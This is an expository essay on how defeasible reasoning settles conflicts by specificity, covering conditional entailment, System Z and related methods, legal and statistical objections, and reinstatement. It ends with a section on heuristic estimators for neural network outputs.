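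A priority order is a transitive relation in which no default ranks below itself. It may leave some pairs of defaults unranked. The order is admissible if it meets this condition for every default φ → ψ:

- If a set Δ of defaults, together with the general knowledge and φ, implies ¬ψ, then some default in Δ ranks below φ → ψ.

The condition describes a situation in which φ is the only evidence. On the conditional reading, the default φ → ψ is about this situation, so its conclusion should prevail there. Any set of defaults that conflicts with it must therefore include one with lower priority. The definition uses ordinary logic to determine what follows, so defaults also support inferences from ¬ψ to ¬φ, as they do for Poole.

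Suppose we know only that Edna is an emu. She is then a bird, and the bird default implies that she flies, which contradicts the emu default. The bird default must therefore rank below the emu default. If we know only that she is a bird, the emu default doesn't conflict with her flying, because she may be another kind of bird. So the emu default need not rank below the bird default.

A default with an additional condition also gets higher priority. Given that Diego is an eager libero, the default that liberos do not kick conflicts with the default that eager liberos kick, so the libero default must rank lower. By the same reasoning, the player default ranks below the libero default. It follows that Diego kicks, as it does in defeasible logic programming.

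Sometimes a conflict only tells us that one of several defaults must rank lower. We can number the three defaults in Fred's case:

- δ1: adult → employed
- δ2: student → ¬employed
- δ3: student → adult

If we know only that Fred is a student, δ1 and δ3 together imply that he is employed, which contradicts δ2. So δ1 or δ3 must rank below δ2. Likewise, δ1 and δ2 together imply that he is not an adult, because an adult would be employed. This contradicts δ3, so δ1 or δ2 must rank below δ3.

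Suppose δ1 does not rank below δ2. Then δ3 must rank below δ2. So δ2 can't rank below δ3, and the second constraint requires δ1 to rank below δ3. By transitivity, δ1 ranks below δ2, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with δ2 and δ3 exchanged shows that δ1 must rank below δ3. The three admissible orders therefore all put δ1 at the bottom and differ only in whether δ2 ranks below δ3, δ3 ranks below δ2, or neither ranks below the other.

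### From an order to a conclusion

A model is a complete description of a situation that is consistent with the evidence and the strict rules. It violates a default if the default's condition is true in it and the conclusion is false. Given a priority order, one model is preferable to another if they violate different sets of defaults and every default that only the first violates ranks below some default that only the second violates. A model is preferred if no other model is preferable to it.

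Given that Fred is a student, there are four models:

| Model | Defaults it violates |
|---|---|
| Adult, not employed | δ1 |
| Adult, employed | δ2 |
| Not an adult, not employed | δ3 |
| Not an adult, employed | δ2 and δ3 |

The first model violates only δ1, which ranks below the other two defaults, so it is preferable to every other model in all three orders. Conditional entailment therefore accepts that Fred is an adult and not employed. Poole's criterion also favors the direct argument here, while CP1 leaves the two arguments tied.

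We can conclude that a red bird flies without using priorities. If we know only that Tweety is a red bird, some models violate no defaults, and Tweety flies in all of them. Dung and Son work through a version of this example with the defaults that red birds are birds, penguins are birds, birds fly and penguins don't. In their version, a red bird flies unless it is also a penguin, in which case it does not.

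The method doesn't always favor one side. In the variant where students are normally busy and busy people are normally not employed, each of the two defaults about students must rank above at least one of the other two. An admissible order can put either "adults are employed" or "busy people are not employed" at the bottom. We find from the definition that Fred is an adult and busy in every preferred model, but he is employed in some and not in others.

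### Testing a conclusion with arguments

Comparing all models is impractical for larger sets of rules, so Geffner and Pearl give a proof procedure based on arguments. Dung and Son describe an argument in this procedure as a consistent set of assumptions. In Geffner's account, arguments of different strength interact and the strongest win.

A test that follows from the definition of preferred models shows how this works. The test is a reconstruction, so its steps may differ from those of the published procedure.

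A set A of assumptions that is consistent with the evidence can conflict with other sets that are also consistent with the evidence. Under a given admissible order, if each such conflicting set S contains an assumption that ranks below one that is in A but not in S, every preferred model satisfies all of A.

To see why, suppose that a preferred model violates some assumption in A, and let S be the set of assumptions it satisfies. If S is consistent with A, some model satisfies both and is preferable to the original. Otherwise, we remove from S every assumption that ranks below a member of A that S lacks. The remaining assumptions are consistent with A, since any remaining conflict would involve another assumption low enough to remove. Some model therefore satisfies them along with all of A, and it violates an assumption in S only if that assumption ranks below one that the new model gains.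 The new model is thus preferable to the original, which is a contradiction.

For Fred, let A be the set containing δ2 and δ3. Any set that conflicts with A must contain δ1 and lack δ2 or δ3. Since δ1 ranks below both, A passes the test in every admissible order. Together, A and the strict rules imply "adult" and "not employed".

Admissibility is the same test applied to a single default when its condition is the only evidence. This explains why conditional entailment accepts a default's conclusion when the default's condition is all we know. Dung and Son call this property conditioning.

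A single winning argument is sufficient for a conclusion but not necessary. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, nobody is both a dove and a hawk, and all doves and hawks follow politics. Dick is a Quaker and a Republican, and some admissible orders don't rank the two defaults against each other. Neither the argument that he is a dove nor the argument that he is a hawk wins, but every preferred model satisfies one of the defaults, so Dick follows politics in all of them. A complete procedure must therefore also consider arguments in combination. Defeasible logic programming leaves undecided whether Dick follows politics, because each argument that he does depends on a claim that the other blocks.

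### What changes when we order defaults

Conditional entailment accepts the statements that hold in every preferred model, so it also accepts whatever follows strictly from them. This avoids the failure in Poole's combined example. The rules about Fred and those about Edna constrain different defaults, and in every preferred model Fred is not employed and Edna does not fly. The statement g1 follows strictly from these, so conditional entailment accepts it, whereas defeasible logic programming does not.

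The two approaches also differ when we learn something we already expected. Defeasible logic programming concludes that Fred is an adult and that he is not employed. If we then add "Fred is an adult" to the facts, the argument that he is employed needs only the default about adults. This makes it incomparable with the opposing argument, so the system no longer concludes that Fred is not employed. Dung and Son describe the same behavior in Simari and Loui's system, using an example where we learn that a penguin is a bird.

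Under conditional entailment, the new fact eliminates only the last two rows of Fred's table. The first row is still preferred, so both conclusions stand. This is an example of cumulativity, which means that adding an accepted conclusion to the evidence does not remove any other conclusion. The priority order does not change, because it depends only on the rules.

Contradictory defaults cause much more trouble for conditional entailment than for Poole's definition. Suppose one default makes elephants gray and another makes them not gray. Given only that Clyde is an elephant, each default opposes the other, so each would have to rank below the other, and no admissible order exists. There are then no preferred models, and on Dung and Son's reading every statement follows. This includes statements about Edna if her rules are in the same collection, since an admissible order must rank every default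 in the collection. Poole's definition treats the two arguments about Clyde as tied.

Something similar happens in Fred's case if "adults are employed" becomes a strict rule. By Geffner and Pearl's definition, the default from "student" to "adult" and the default from "student" to "not employed" would each have to rank below the other. Conditional entailment treats the rules as inconsistent because they imply that a typical student both has a job and doesn't. Under Poole's criterion, the same change only produces a tie.

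Dung and Son think a reasoner should be able to accept a pair of conflicting defaults such as p → q and p → ¬q. Given p, they conclude neither q nor ¬q. If we then learn q, conditioning and cumulativity together would require us to conclude ¬q as well, even though the evidence contradicts it. Dung and Son therefore prefer to identify the sets of rules for which these properties hold rather than impose them on all rules.

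### Should priorities depend on the evidence?

Dung and Son's main objection is that a priority may hold only under certain conditions, while an admissible order applies to every case. The difficulty appeared earlier in their chain of defaults with a broken link. Their example for conditional entailment has one strict rule, that young adults are adults, and three defaults:

- Adults are normally married.
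- Students are normally not married.
- Students are normally young adults.

As in Fred's case, every admissible order ranks the default about adults lowest. The conclusion is that a student who is a young adult is not married, and Dung and Son agree.

Now take a student who is an adult but not a young one. Every model violates the default that students are young adults. Each model must also violate either the default that adults are married or the default that students are not married. The first of these has lower priority, so conditional entailment again concludes that the student is not married. Dung and Son object that the default about unmarried students was more specific only because students are normally young adults, and this student is not one. They would leave the student's marital status open, as do all the accounts of inheritance networks they cite.

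In their own system, a priority depends on the defaults that connect the two conditions. One default is more specific than another with respect to a set K of defaults if three things hold:

1. The conclusions of the two defaults are incompatible, given the general knowledge.
2. The condition of the first default leads to the condition of the second by strict rules and the defaults in K.
3. This derivation doesn't produce a contradiction.

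The priority applies only when the reasoner can use the defaults in K. Here K contains only the default that students are young adults. The reasoner can use this default for a typical student, so the default about unmarried students takes priority. But the evidence rules it out for the older student, so two sets of defaults are equally acceptable, one for each conclusion.

Dung and Son prove that this method agrees with a standard account of inheritance networks whenever the network is consistent and has no cycles. They describe conditional entailment as too weak for inheritance reasoning, but in the older student example it is too strong by their standard, because it supports a conclusion where the networks support none.

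A defender of Geffner and Pearl could point out that people who are exceptional in one way may not be in others. Suppose that adults are normally employed, students normally are not, and students normally have a card that is issued only to adults. Fred is an adult student without a card. These rules have the same form as Dung and Son's example, with having a card in place of being a young adult, so Dung and Son's method leaves open whether Fred is employed. But lacking a card seems a poor reason to ignore the default that students are not employed.

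The two examples seem different because we know that age affects whether people are married and assume that having a card does not affect whether they have a job. The rules contain neither piece of information, so no method that uses only their form can treat the two examples differently. Geffner's later paper *Causal Default Reasoning* distinguishes preferences based on specificity from those that arise in causal domains, and proposes separate principles for the second kind.

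Making priorities conditional also creates two technical problems. First, a set of about 4n defaults can contain 2ⁿ different sets K that make one default more specific than another. Dung and Son avoid listing them by translating the rules into Reiter's default logic, and the translation grows only polynomially. Second, some collections of rules have no acceptable set of defaults under their definition. Dung and Son prove that an acceptable set exists, and that cumulativity holds, if we can arrange statements in levels so that every default leads from lower levels to a higher one and all the statements in a strict rule are on the same level. The rules about students and marriage satisfy this condition.

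### System Z and other ways to choose an order

Several related methods derive a single ranking from the rules instead of considering every admissible order. The best known, Pearl's System Z, sorts the defaults into levels by looking for defaults that the others tolerate. A set of defaults tolerates a given default if, in some situation, that default's condition and conclusion are both true and no default in the set is violated.

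All the defaults that the full set tolerates go into level 0. We remove them and repeat this with the rest to get level 1, and so on. For example, suppose the defaults are that birds fly, birds have wings and penguins do not fly. The first two go into level 0. The third goes into level 1, because a penguin that doesn't fly violates the default that birds fly. A situation that violates no defaults has rank 0, and any other situation has a rank one higher than the highest level at which it violates a default.

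This handles red birds correctly, but it can't conclude that penguins have wings. A penguin that doesn't fly already violates a default at level 0 and so has rank 1. If it also has no wings, it violates another default at the same level, but its rank stays 1.

Lexicographic entailment solves this problem by counting satisfied defaults. It starts at the highest level and prefers the situation that satisfies more defaults there, moving to the next level down only if the counts are equal. A penguin with wings satisfies one more default than a penguin without them, so the method yields the conclusion that penguins have wings. System W, a later method, keeps the levels of System Z but compares which defaults two situations violate at each level instead of how many.

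Maximum-entropy entailment gives each default a weight and ranks a situation by the total weight of the defaults it violates. It chooses the weights so that, for every default, the lowest-ranked exception ranks exactly one step above the lowest-ranked case that follows the default. For example, the default that birds fly gets weight 1, and the default that penguins don't fly gets weight 2 because a flightless penguin already has rank 1 for violating the default about birds.

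Eiter and Lukasiewicz use a penguin example to show how much these choices matter. They add the defaults that metal-winged things fly and that light things fly, then ask about a light, metal-winged penguin, a case they think the rules leave ambiguous. The next table gives their results for the two penguin questions, and its last column applies the definitions to Dung and Son's older student.

| Method | Do penguins have wings? | Does a light, metal-winged penguin fly? | Is the older student married? |
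|---|---|---|---|
| ε-entailment | open | open | open |
| System Z | open | no | open |
| Lexicographic entailment | yes | no | no |
| Maximum-entropy entailment | yes | yes | no |
| Conditional entailment | yes | open | no |

System Z and lexicographic entailment put the two new defaults in level 0, below the default about penguins, so they conclude that the light, metal-winged penguin does not fly. But the new defaults are in level 0 only because no rule relates penguins to light or metal-winged things, so nothing forces them higher. Maximum-entropy entailment adds up the weights of the violated defaults and concludes that the penguin flies, because flying violates one default of weight 2 and not flying violates three of weight 1.

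Conditional entailment leaves the question open because the admissible orders differ. All of them rank the default about birds below the one about penguins, but some rank the default about metal-winged things above the one about penguins and others rank it below. Leaving the question open seems right when comparing arguments from unrelated sources, since an arbitrary choice of levels or weights shouldn't decide which side wins.

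The table's first and last columns support Geffner and Pearl's defense. Every method listed that concludes that penguins have wings also concludes that the older student is not married. In both cases the individual is already an exception to one default, and the method assumes that another default still applies. System Z gives the answer that Dung and Son want for the student, but only because it stops distinguishing between situations that have already violated a default at a high enough level.

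Boutilier (1992) extends System Z in a way that approximates the weighted counting of maximum-entropy entailment, and says the result is very similar to conditional entailment. In *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints*, Lukasiewicz generalizes System Z, lexicographic entailment and conditional entailment to rules that constrain conditional probabilities, and finds that the new versions behave much like the originals.

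### The cost of considering every order

Conditional entailment is the hardest method in the table to compute. Eiter and Lukasiewicz prove that deciding whether a conclusion follows is Π₂ᵖ-complete. This class is one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies problems by how many layers of search they seem to need.

We can show that a conclusion does not follow by finding an admissible order and a preferred model in which the conclusion is false. But to check that the model is preferred, we have to rule out every model that might be preferable to it, and there may be exponentially many.

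A single ranking makes the search easier to organize, because we can find the lowest rank compatible with the evidence by repeatedly halving the range of possible ranks, and then examine only models of that rank. Conditional entailment provides no such ranking, since two models may be incomparable and the possible models can split into exponentially many groups with no preferences between them.

The problem is still Π₂ᵖ-complete even when every default leads from a conjunction of positive statements to a single literal and the strict rules are equally simple. All the defaults about Edna, Fred and Diego have this form. For such rules, Eiter and Lukasiewicz report that ε-entailment and System Z take polynomial time, while lexicographic and maximum-entropy entailment remain intractable. They also report that these last two methods become tractable when the conclusions of defaults don't feed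 back into the strict rules and the defaults fall into separate groups of limited size.

With only a few defaults, we can still derive the constraints on the priority order and compare the models by hand. Checking whether any admissible order exists is also easier than computing which conclusions follow from the defaults. Eiter and Lukasiewicz prove that an admissible order exists exactly when some ranking fits all the rules, and deciding this takes polynomial time when the rules have the simple form. This check can show that a set of defaults is contradictory before anyone relies on its conclusions.

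## Should specificity settle conflicts at all?

Poole, Simari and Loui, Wirth and Stolzenburg, and Geffner and Pearl disagree about which side of a conflict is more specific, but they all let the more specific side win. Other researchers doubt that the more specific side should win.

### Other reasons to prefer an argument

Suppose the weather service gives us the default that dark clouds normally bring rain, and an old almanac says that dark clouds on a Friday normally don't. On a Friday with dark clouds, all the criteria described so far favor the almanac's default because it has an extra condition. Most people would instead trust the weather service and expect rain. A criterion that uses only the rules can't account for this difference in reliability, because the rules don't include their sources.

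According to Capobianco and colleagues, Prakken and Vreeswijk (2002) argue in *Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* that specificity is not a general principle of common-sense reasoning, and that users have to define criteria that suit their own domain. Dung and Son mention Gerard Vreeswijk's milder objection that specificity may not be the only principle to use in some situations. They grant that this may be true but set it aside.

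Capobianco and colleagues reply that specificity is the only known principle that decides between conflicting arguments from their syntax alone, and that in many domains it is hard to write down a preference relation by hand. They therefore offer specificity as a default criterion when the user hasn't defined another. Someone who knows about the almanac can instead declare that the weather service wins. *Specificity by default* describes a system that ranks arguments by specificity and lets the user add explicit priorities. *Specificity and context dependent preferences in argumentation systems* (2022) goes further and treats specificity as just one kind of context-dependent preference, handled like the others.

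This reply is reasonable, but it works only if somebody notices the problem and declares a priority. Otherwise the program follows the almanac, and nothing in its answer distinguishes this case from one where specificity works well.

### Specific rules in law

Lawyers have adopted the principle explicitly. Prakken (1991), in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law*, notes that continental legal systems generally accept it for legislation. He uses it to help separate easy legal questions from hard ones, since a question with two defensible answers becomes easy if the argument for one of them is more specific.

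In one of Prakken's examples, contracts normally bind only the parties, but a contract for renting a house also binds anyone who later buys the house. Every rental contract is a contract, so the rule about renting is more specific and wins. Prakken then adds an exception to the rule about renting: if the tenant has agreed to it, the contract binds only the parties. This exception defeats the rule about renting, so the new owner is not bound.

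A different example shows what he thinks the principle is for. A wall near a road has loose bricks, and four defaults apply:

- A wall with loose bricks has a maintenance deficiency.
- A wall with loose bricks near a road is a dangerous situation.
- The landlord, not the tenant, must deal with a maintenance deficiency.
- The tenant, not the landlord, must deal with a dangerous situation.

The argument that the tenant must act uses more of the facts, because it also depends on the wall being near a road. It is therefore preferred under Ronald Loui's 1987 definition, and also under CP1 if we apply its definition. Under Poole's definition the arguments are incomparable, because "maintenance deficiency" activates only one of them and "dangerous situation" activates only the other.

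Prakken sides with Poole. The rule about dangerous situations applies whether or not they involve poor maintenance, so we can't say that the legislator meant it as an exception to the rule about maintenance. On this account, a more specific rule wins because whoever wrote it presumably intended an exception. Most people reason the same way about emus and birds, but this reasoning doesn't support preferring an argument merely because it uses more facts.

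Even with a clear exception, the result can depend on how we write the rules. A sales contract normally obliges the seller to deliver and the buyer to pay, but a seller need not deliver if the buyer refuses to pay. Must the buyer still pay? If a single default creates both obligations, the exception defeats the whole default and Prakken's theory no longer supports the duty to pay. If each obligation has its own default, the duty to pay survives. Prakken thinks the answer depends on whether the two obligations are connected, which is a legal question, not a logical one.

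Law also settles conflicts by recency and authority. A newer law normally prevails over an older one, and a law from a higher authority over one from a lower authority. Authority normally comes first, so a town can't override a national statute by writing a narrower rule. By a traditional maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, which puts specificity ahead of recency. Prakken's 1991 theory covers only specificity, and he insists that the meaning of the rules alone should determine it, so authority and recency would need a separate ranking.

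A fixed order among the three principles avoids a problem that we would have if we simply counted how many of them favor each rule. Suppose three rules set different fines for parking an electric car:

| Rule applies to | Specificity | Authority | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| All cars | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| All vehicles | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Two of the three principles favor the rule for electric cars over the rule for all cars. Two favor the rule for all cars over the rule for all vehicles, and two favor the rule for all vehicles over the rule for electric cars. Counting principles therefore produces a cycle, in which no rule beats both of the others. If authority always comes first, however, the rule for all cars wins.

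### Total evidence

John Pollock, whose theory of warrant Simari and Loui used, rejected specificity as a separate kind of defeat. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he accepts only rebutting and undercutting. As far as he knew, every intuitive example of specificity in the literature came from a few special kinds of reasoning in which we must use all the relevant evidence we have.

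His main example is the statistical syllogism. Suppose that c is an F, and that the probability of being G given F is at least r, where r is greater than 0.5. This is a defeasible reason to believe that c is G, and its strength depends on r. The reason is undercut if c is also an H and the probability of being G given both F and H differs from the probability given F alone.

If 95% of birds fly, we have a reason to believe that Edna flies. Learning that she is an emu undercuts that reason, because the probability that a bird flies is much lower if the bird is an emu. Pollock's rule and a specificity criterion give the same result in this case.

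Pollock's rule and a specificity criterion can give different results when the additional information doesn't support a conclusion of its own. Suppose Tweety has an injured wing and half of the birds with such an injury can fly. Half is not enough for an argument that Tweety doesn't fly, so a specificity criterion has nothing to compare with the argument that Tweety flies. Pollock's rule still undercuts that argument, because the probability that Tweety flies has dropped from 95% to 50%.

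His rule also gives a better result in the almanac example. The fact that it is Friday undercuts the inference from dark clouds to rain only if we have reason to believe that the probability of rain is different on Fridays, and an almanac we don't trust gives us no such reason.

Pollock accepts similar requirements for some other kinds of reasoning, and credits Donald Nute with pointing them out in various kinds of legal and moral reasoning. But he sees no reason to think that they apply to defeasible reasoning in general. Defending specificity as a universal principle would therefore require a convincing example from outside these areas.

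### How far probability supports the preference

To check how much of the preference for specific arguments follows from probability, we can read each default as a claim that its conclusion holds in at least 95% of the cases where its condition holds. Edna is both an emu and a bird. All emus are birds, so the things that are both are just the emus, and at least 95% of emus don't fly. The percentage of birds that fly doesn't affect this.

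Suppose at least 95% of students are adults and at most 5% of students are employed. Then at most 5/95 of adult students, or about 5.3%, are employed. Learning that Fred, a student, is also an adult should therefore hardly change our belief that he has no job. On this point, probability supports conditional entailment, which still concludes that he has no job, over defeasible logic programming, which no longer does.

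The calculation doesn't help with the two arguments about the wall. Legal duties aren't frequencies, so we can use letters instead. Suppose 95% of the cases with both a and b have c, and 95% of the cases with c have d. These figures don't determine how many cases with a and b have d, because those cases may be a small and unusual part of the cases with c. A second chain that starts from a alone and leads to "not d" has the same weakness. The figures give no reason to prefer the chain that starts from more facts, although CP1 ranks it higher.

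Under a strictly probabilistic reading, as under ε-entailment, we can't conclude from "birds fly" that red birds fly. *On Specificity in Default Logic* lists this sensitivity to irrelevant information as one of two weaknesses of nonmonotonic logics (logics in which new information can remove a conclusion). The other is insensitivity to specificity. The paper bases its own priorities on Geffner and Pearl's principle that each default has a context in which no other default may defeat it.

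This principle, which also underlies the admissible priority orders, gives us a non-numerical reason to prefer specific rules. Without the principle, the emu default could fail in the very situation it was written for.

Neufeld and Poole also rank explanations by probability, but their ranking doesn't justify specificity. They suggest measuring an explanation by the probability of its assumptions given the statement it explains. If defaults are ordinary "if–then" statements, the two explanations about Edna tie with a probability of 1. "If Edna is an emu, she doesn't fly" is certain to be true given that she doesn't fly, and "if Edna is a bird, she flies" is certain to be true given that she flies. The measure makes more sense in diagnosis, where all the explanations are for the same known observation.

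### Priorities without a conflict

Dung and Son report that Moinard objected to Poole's definition because it can create priorities even among defaults that are consistent with one another. Moinard also suggested five principles for establishing priorities.

Suppose that birds normally have wings and that emus normally have blue necks. Edna can have both, so the two defaults don't conflict. But "Edna is a bird" activates only the argument that she has wings, while "Edna is an emu" activates both arguments. The argument that she has a blue neck is therefore strictly more specific by Poole's definition.

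One reply is that the ranking is harmless if we never use it. Defeasible logic programming compares two arguments only when one attacks the other, and Dung and Son give one default priority over another only when the two have incompatible conclusions.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the facts of a case can create a conflict that the general rules don't contain. Suppose a keeper tells us that Edna lacks either wings or a blue neck. The two arguments now conflict, and Poole's criterion prefers the one for the blue neck, so we conclude that Edna has no wings. Defeasible logic programming gives the same result if we write the keeper's report as two strict rules: if Edna has wings, she doesn't have a blue neck, and if she has a blue neck, she doesn't have wings.

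Yet whoever wrote the rule about necks wasn't describing an exception to the rule about wings, and the rules give no indication of which feature Edna is more likely to lack. Conditional entailment leaves the question open if we enter the keeper's report as evidence, because the two defaults don't conflict under the general knowledge and an admissible order need not rank them.

But if we enter the report as general knowledge, conditional entailment also concludes that Edna has no wings. The wing default then conflicts with the neck default for any emu the report covers, so the wing default must rank lower. The answer again depends on how the author sorts the knowledge.

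### Should a defeated argument return?

In the football example, the argument that players kick loses to the argument that liberos don't, which loses to the argument that eager liberos do. Defeasible logic programming then reinstates the argument about players. John Horty objected to this step in 2001 with a similar example about a magic penguin. If the penguin flies, it does so because it is magic, not because it is a bird.

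For Diego and the magic penguin, reinstatement doesn't change the answer, because the reinstated argument has the same conclusion as the one that rescued it. Horty therefore gave an example in which the conclusions differ. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, discusses it in detail. There are three defaults:

- Microsoft employees normally have at least a million dollars.
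- New Microsoft employees normally have less than half a million.
- New Microsoft employees in department X normally have at least half a million.

Jeff is a new employee in department X. The default about new employees defeats the default that employees in general are millionaires, and the default about department X defeats the one about new employees. If we then reinstate the general default, we conclude that Jeff is a millionaire. But we know only that he is an exception among new employees, so he may have six hundred thousand dollars.

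Conditional entailment gives the same answer without reinstating any argument. By its definition, the default about employees must rank lowest and the default about department X highest. There are three possibilities for Jeff:

| Jeff's wealth | Defaults violated |
|---|---|
| At least a million | new employees |
| Between half a million and a million | employees, new employees |
| Less than half a million | employees, department X |

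The first possibility is preferable to the second because it violates fewer defaults, and to the third because the default about new employees ranks below the one about department X. So Jeff is a millionaire in every preferred model. System Z ranks the first two possibilities equally and derives only that he has at least half a million. This weaker conclusion is the right one, and System Z reaches it because it ignores further violations at lower levels. For the same reason, it can't derive that penguins have wings.

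Prakken agrees with Horty about Jeff but does not agree that we should give up reinstatement. He blames the way the rules are written. He gives each default an exception clause and adds a rule that every new employee is an exception to the default that Microsoft employees are millionaires. That rule still applies when Jeff turns out to be an unusual new employee, so the default stays blocked.

Pollock's rule for the statistical syllogism has the same effect. New employees have a different probability of being millionaires than employees in general, whatever we learn about department X.

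In other cases, Prakken wants the defeated rule to return. One of his examples is about punishing theft:

- For theft, up to six years in prison is acceptable.
- For theft out of poverty, more than three years is not acceptable.
- For theft during riots, only more than four years is acceptable.

Suppose the rule about riots has priority over the rule about poverty, which has priority over the general rule. Prakken thinks a poor person who steals during a riot should be sentenced to between four and six years. The rule about poverty would have defeated the general rule, but the rule about riots defeats the rule about poverty, so the general rule's six-year maximum still applies. Without it, the sentence would have no upper limit.

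In his other example, John testifies that the suspect stabbed the victim, Bob says the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al says the suspect did. If Al is more credible than Bob, and Bob is more credible than John, it seems reasonable to accept John's statement, because the only evidence against it is Bob's testimony, which Al's overrules.

Prakken attributes the difference to the kind of reasoning involved. In statistical reasoning, information about a subclass replaces information about the larger class, so the general default shouldn't return. Reasons for a longer or shorter criminal sentence only outweigh each other, so a reason can count again when the one that outweighed it is gone.

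Bodanza and Alessio (2017), in *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement*, also trace the problem to specificity. They find that reinstating arguments that are not maximally specific leads to fallacious justifications, and they show that this happens in defeasible logic programming. Their remedy draws on the philosopher Carl Hempel's requirement that statistical explanations use the most specific relevant information available.

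This fits Jeff's case, but the theft example suggests that we can't forbid every argument that has lost to a more specific one from returning. The rule about poverty is more specific than the general rule about theft, yet Prakken wants the general rule to set the upper limit.

Exception clauses can treat the two cases differently, but whoever writes the rule about new employees has to know that the general default exists and add a rule that blocks it. Poole wanted an implicit criterion partly to avoid this kind of dependence. A program could add the blocking rules automatically for statistical defaults, but someone would still have to mark which defaults are statistical.

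### Two losing arguments against two winning ones

Another of Horty's examples has two conflicts about whether Larry, a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood, is rich. Lawyers are normally rich, but public defenders, who are lawyers, normally aren't. People who live in Brentwood are normally rich, but those who rent there normally aren't.

Each argument that Larry is rich loses to a more specific argument that he isn't, so one would expect to conclude that he isn't rich. But the argument about public defenders is incomparable with the one about Brentwood residents, and the argument about tenants is incomparable with the one about lawyers. Each argument that he isn't rich therefore defeats only one of the two arguments that he is. Prakken confirms that systems that collect all arguments before evaluating them don't reach the expected conclusion.

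Defeasible logic programming also leaves the question undecided. If we start with the argument about public defenders, the argument about residents blocks it. The argument about tenants then defeats the argument about residents, and the argument about lawyers blocks the argument about tenants. The natural reply is that public defenders are an exception among lawyers, but that argument is already at the root of the tree, and the restrictions don't allow it to appear again.

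Horty would discard an argument as soon as a better one defeats it, so that the defeated argument can't block any others. Prakken again uses exception clauses. If public defenders are exceptions to the default about lawyers, and tenants are exceptions to the default about residents, both arguments that Larry is rich fail.

Conditional entailment gives the expected answer about Larry without either change. The default about lawyers must rank below the one about public defenders, and the default about residents must rank below the one about tenants. If Larry is rich, he violates the two higher defaults, and if he isn't, he violates the two lower ones. So he is not rich in any preferred model. However, conditional entailment gives the wrong answer about Jeff.

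### Whose intuitions count?

Most of these objections rest on examples in which a conclusion seems wrong. Horty defends the use of such examples on the grounds that the field has no formal semantics to appeal to, and Pollock also treats intuitions about correct reasoning as the ultimate test of a theory.

Prakken is more cautious. He thinks working with formal systems has spoiled logicians' intuitions. We could ask other people, but they often misunderstand the pattern of reasoning, and explaining it gives them the logicians' bias. People also disagree with each other.

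People may also judge examples about familiar subjects using knowledge that isn't in the rules. We know a good deal about lawyers' incomes, and it is hard to ignore this when judging whether Larry is rich. Prakken suspects that some of Horty's other examples seem convincing for this reason. If we add the hidden assumption as a rule, it defeats the unwanted conclusion, and the example no longer counts against the principle.

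He therefore responds to a puzzling example by looking for a general pattern behind it. In the case of Jeff and Larry, he finds that statistics about a subclass override conflicting statistics about the larger class.

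## How can an explanation of a network output be written as a defeasible argument?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. We can read every weight, but we usually can't prove how often the network will produce a given output, because there are too many possible inputs to check.

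Without a proof, we can still make an estimate by calculating some quantities and presuming that others are unrelated. The Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment organization, calls such an account a heuristic explanation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe the reasoning behind it and ask whether it can be formalized.

### The presumption of independence

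Suppose we have estimates of the probabilities of two events, A and B, but know nothing about how the events are related. Under the presumption of independence, we multiply the estimates, so P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). Similarly, we estimate the average, or expected value, of the product of two quantities X and Y by multiplying their averages, so E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² such pairs. We may then notice that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

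The only two primes that differ by one are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, and the original estimate implied with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only the chance of an unusual outcome, not the possibility that someone will notice a connection between the events. This is why Christiano and colleagues call the reasoning defeasible.

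### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any number of heuristic arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, even with no arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a proposed proof, and leaves the question open if the proof fails. The estimator has to accept several arguments because none of them is final. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimate should reflect both.

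Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should respect proofs, and repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimate. They know of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

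A valid argument does not have to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we expect their sum to be 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the true sum.

More recent work focuses on neural networks. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the estimator takes a network's weights, an explanation of its structure and a tolerance for error. The explanation may be as long as the network itself and incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to use it. The goal is to match or beat the usual method of running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works badly for rare events. If an output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, we would need about 10¹⁸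 samples to estimate how often it occurs, but if we know about the conditions, we can multiply their probabilities.

The Alignment Research Center also wants the estimator to deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on each of a hundred n-bit inputs. It should return 100/2ⁿ, rather than the 1 that a sampling method would return, because it has no structural reason to revise its estimate for the other inputs.

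In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for simple networks with random weights. Their method goes through the network layer by layer, tracking means, covariances (which measure how quantities vary together) and, if needed, more complicated relationships among several units. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperforms sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents this as an early step toward doing the same for trained networks.

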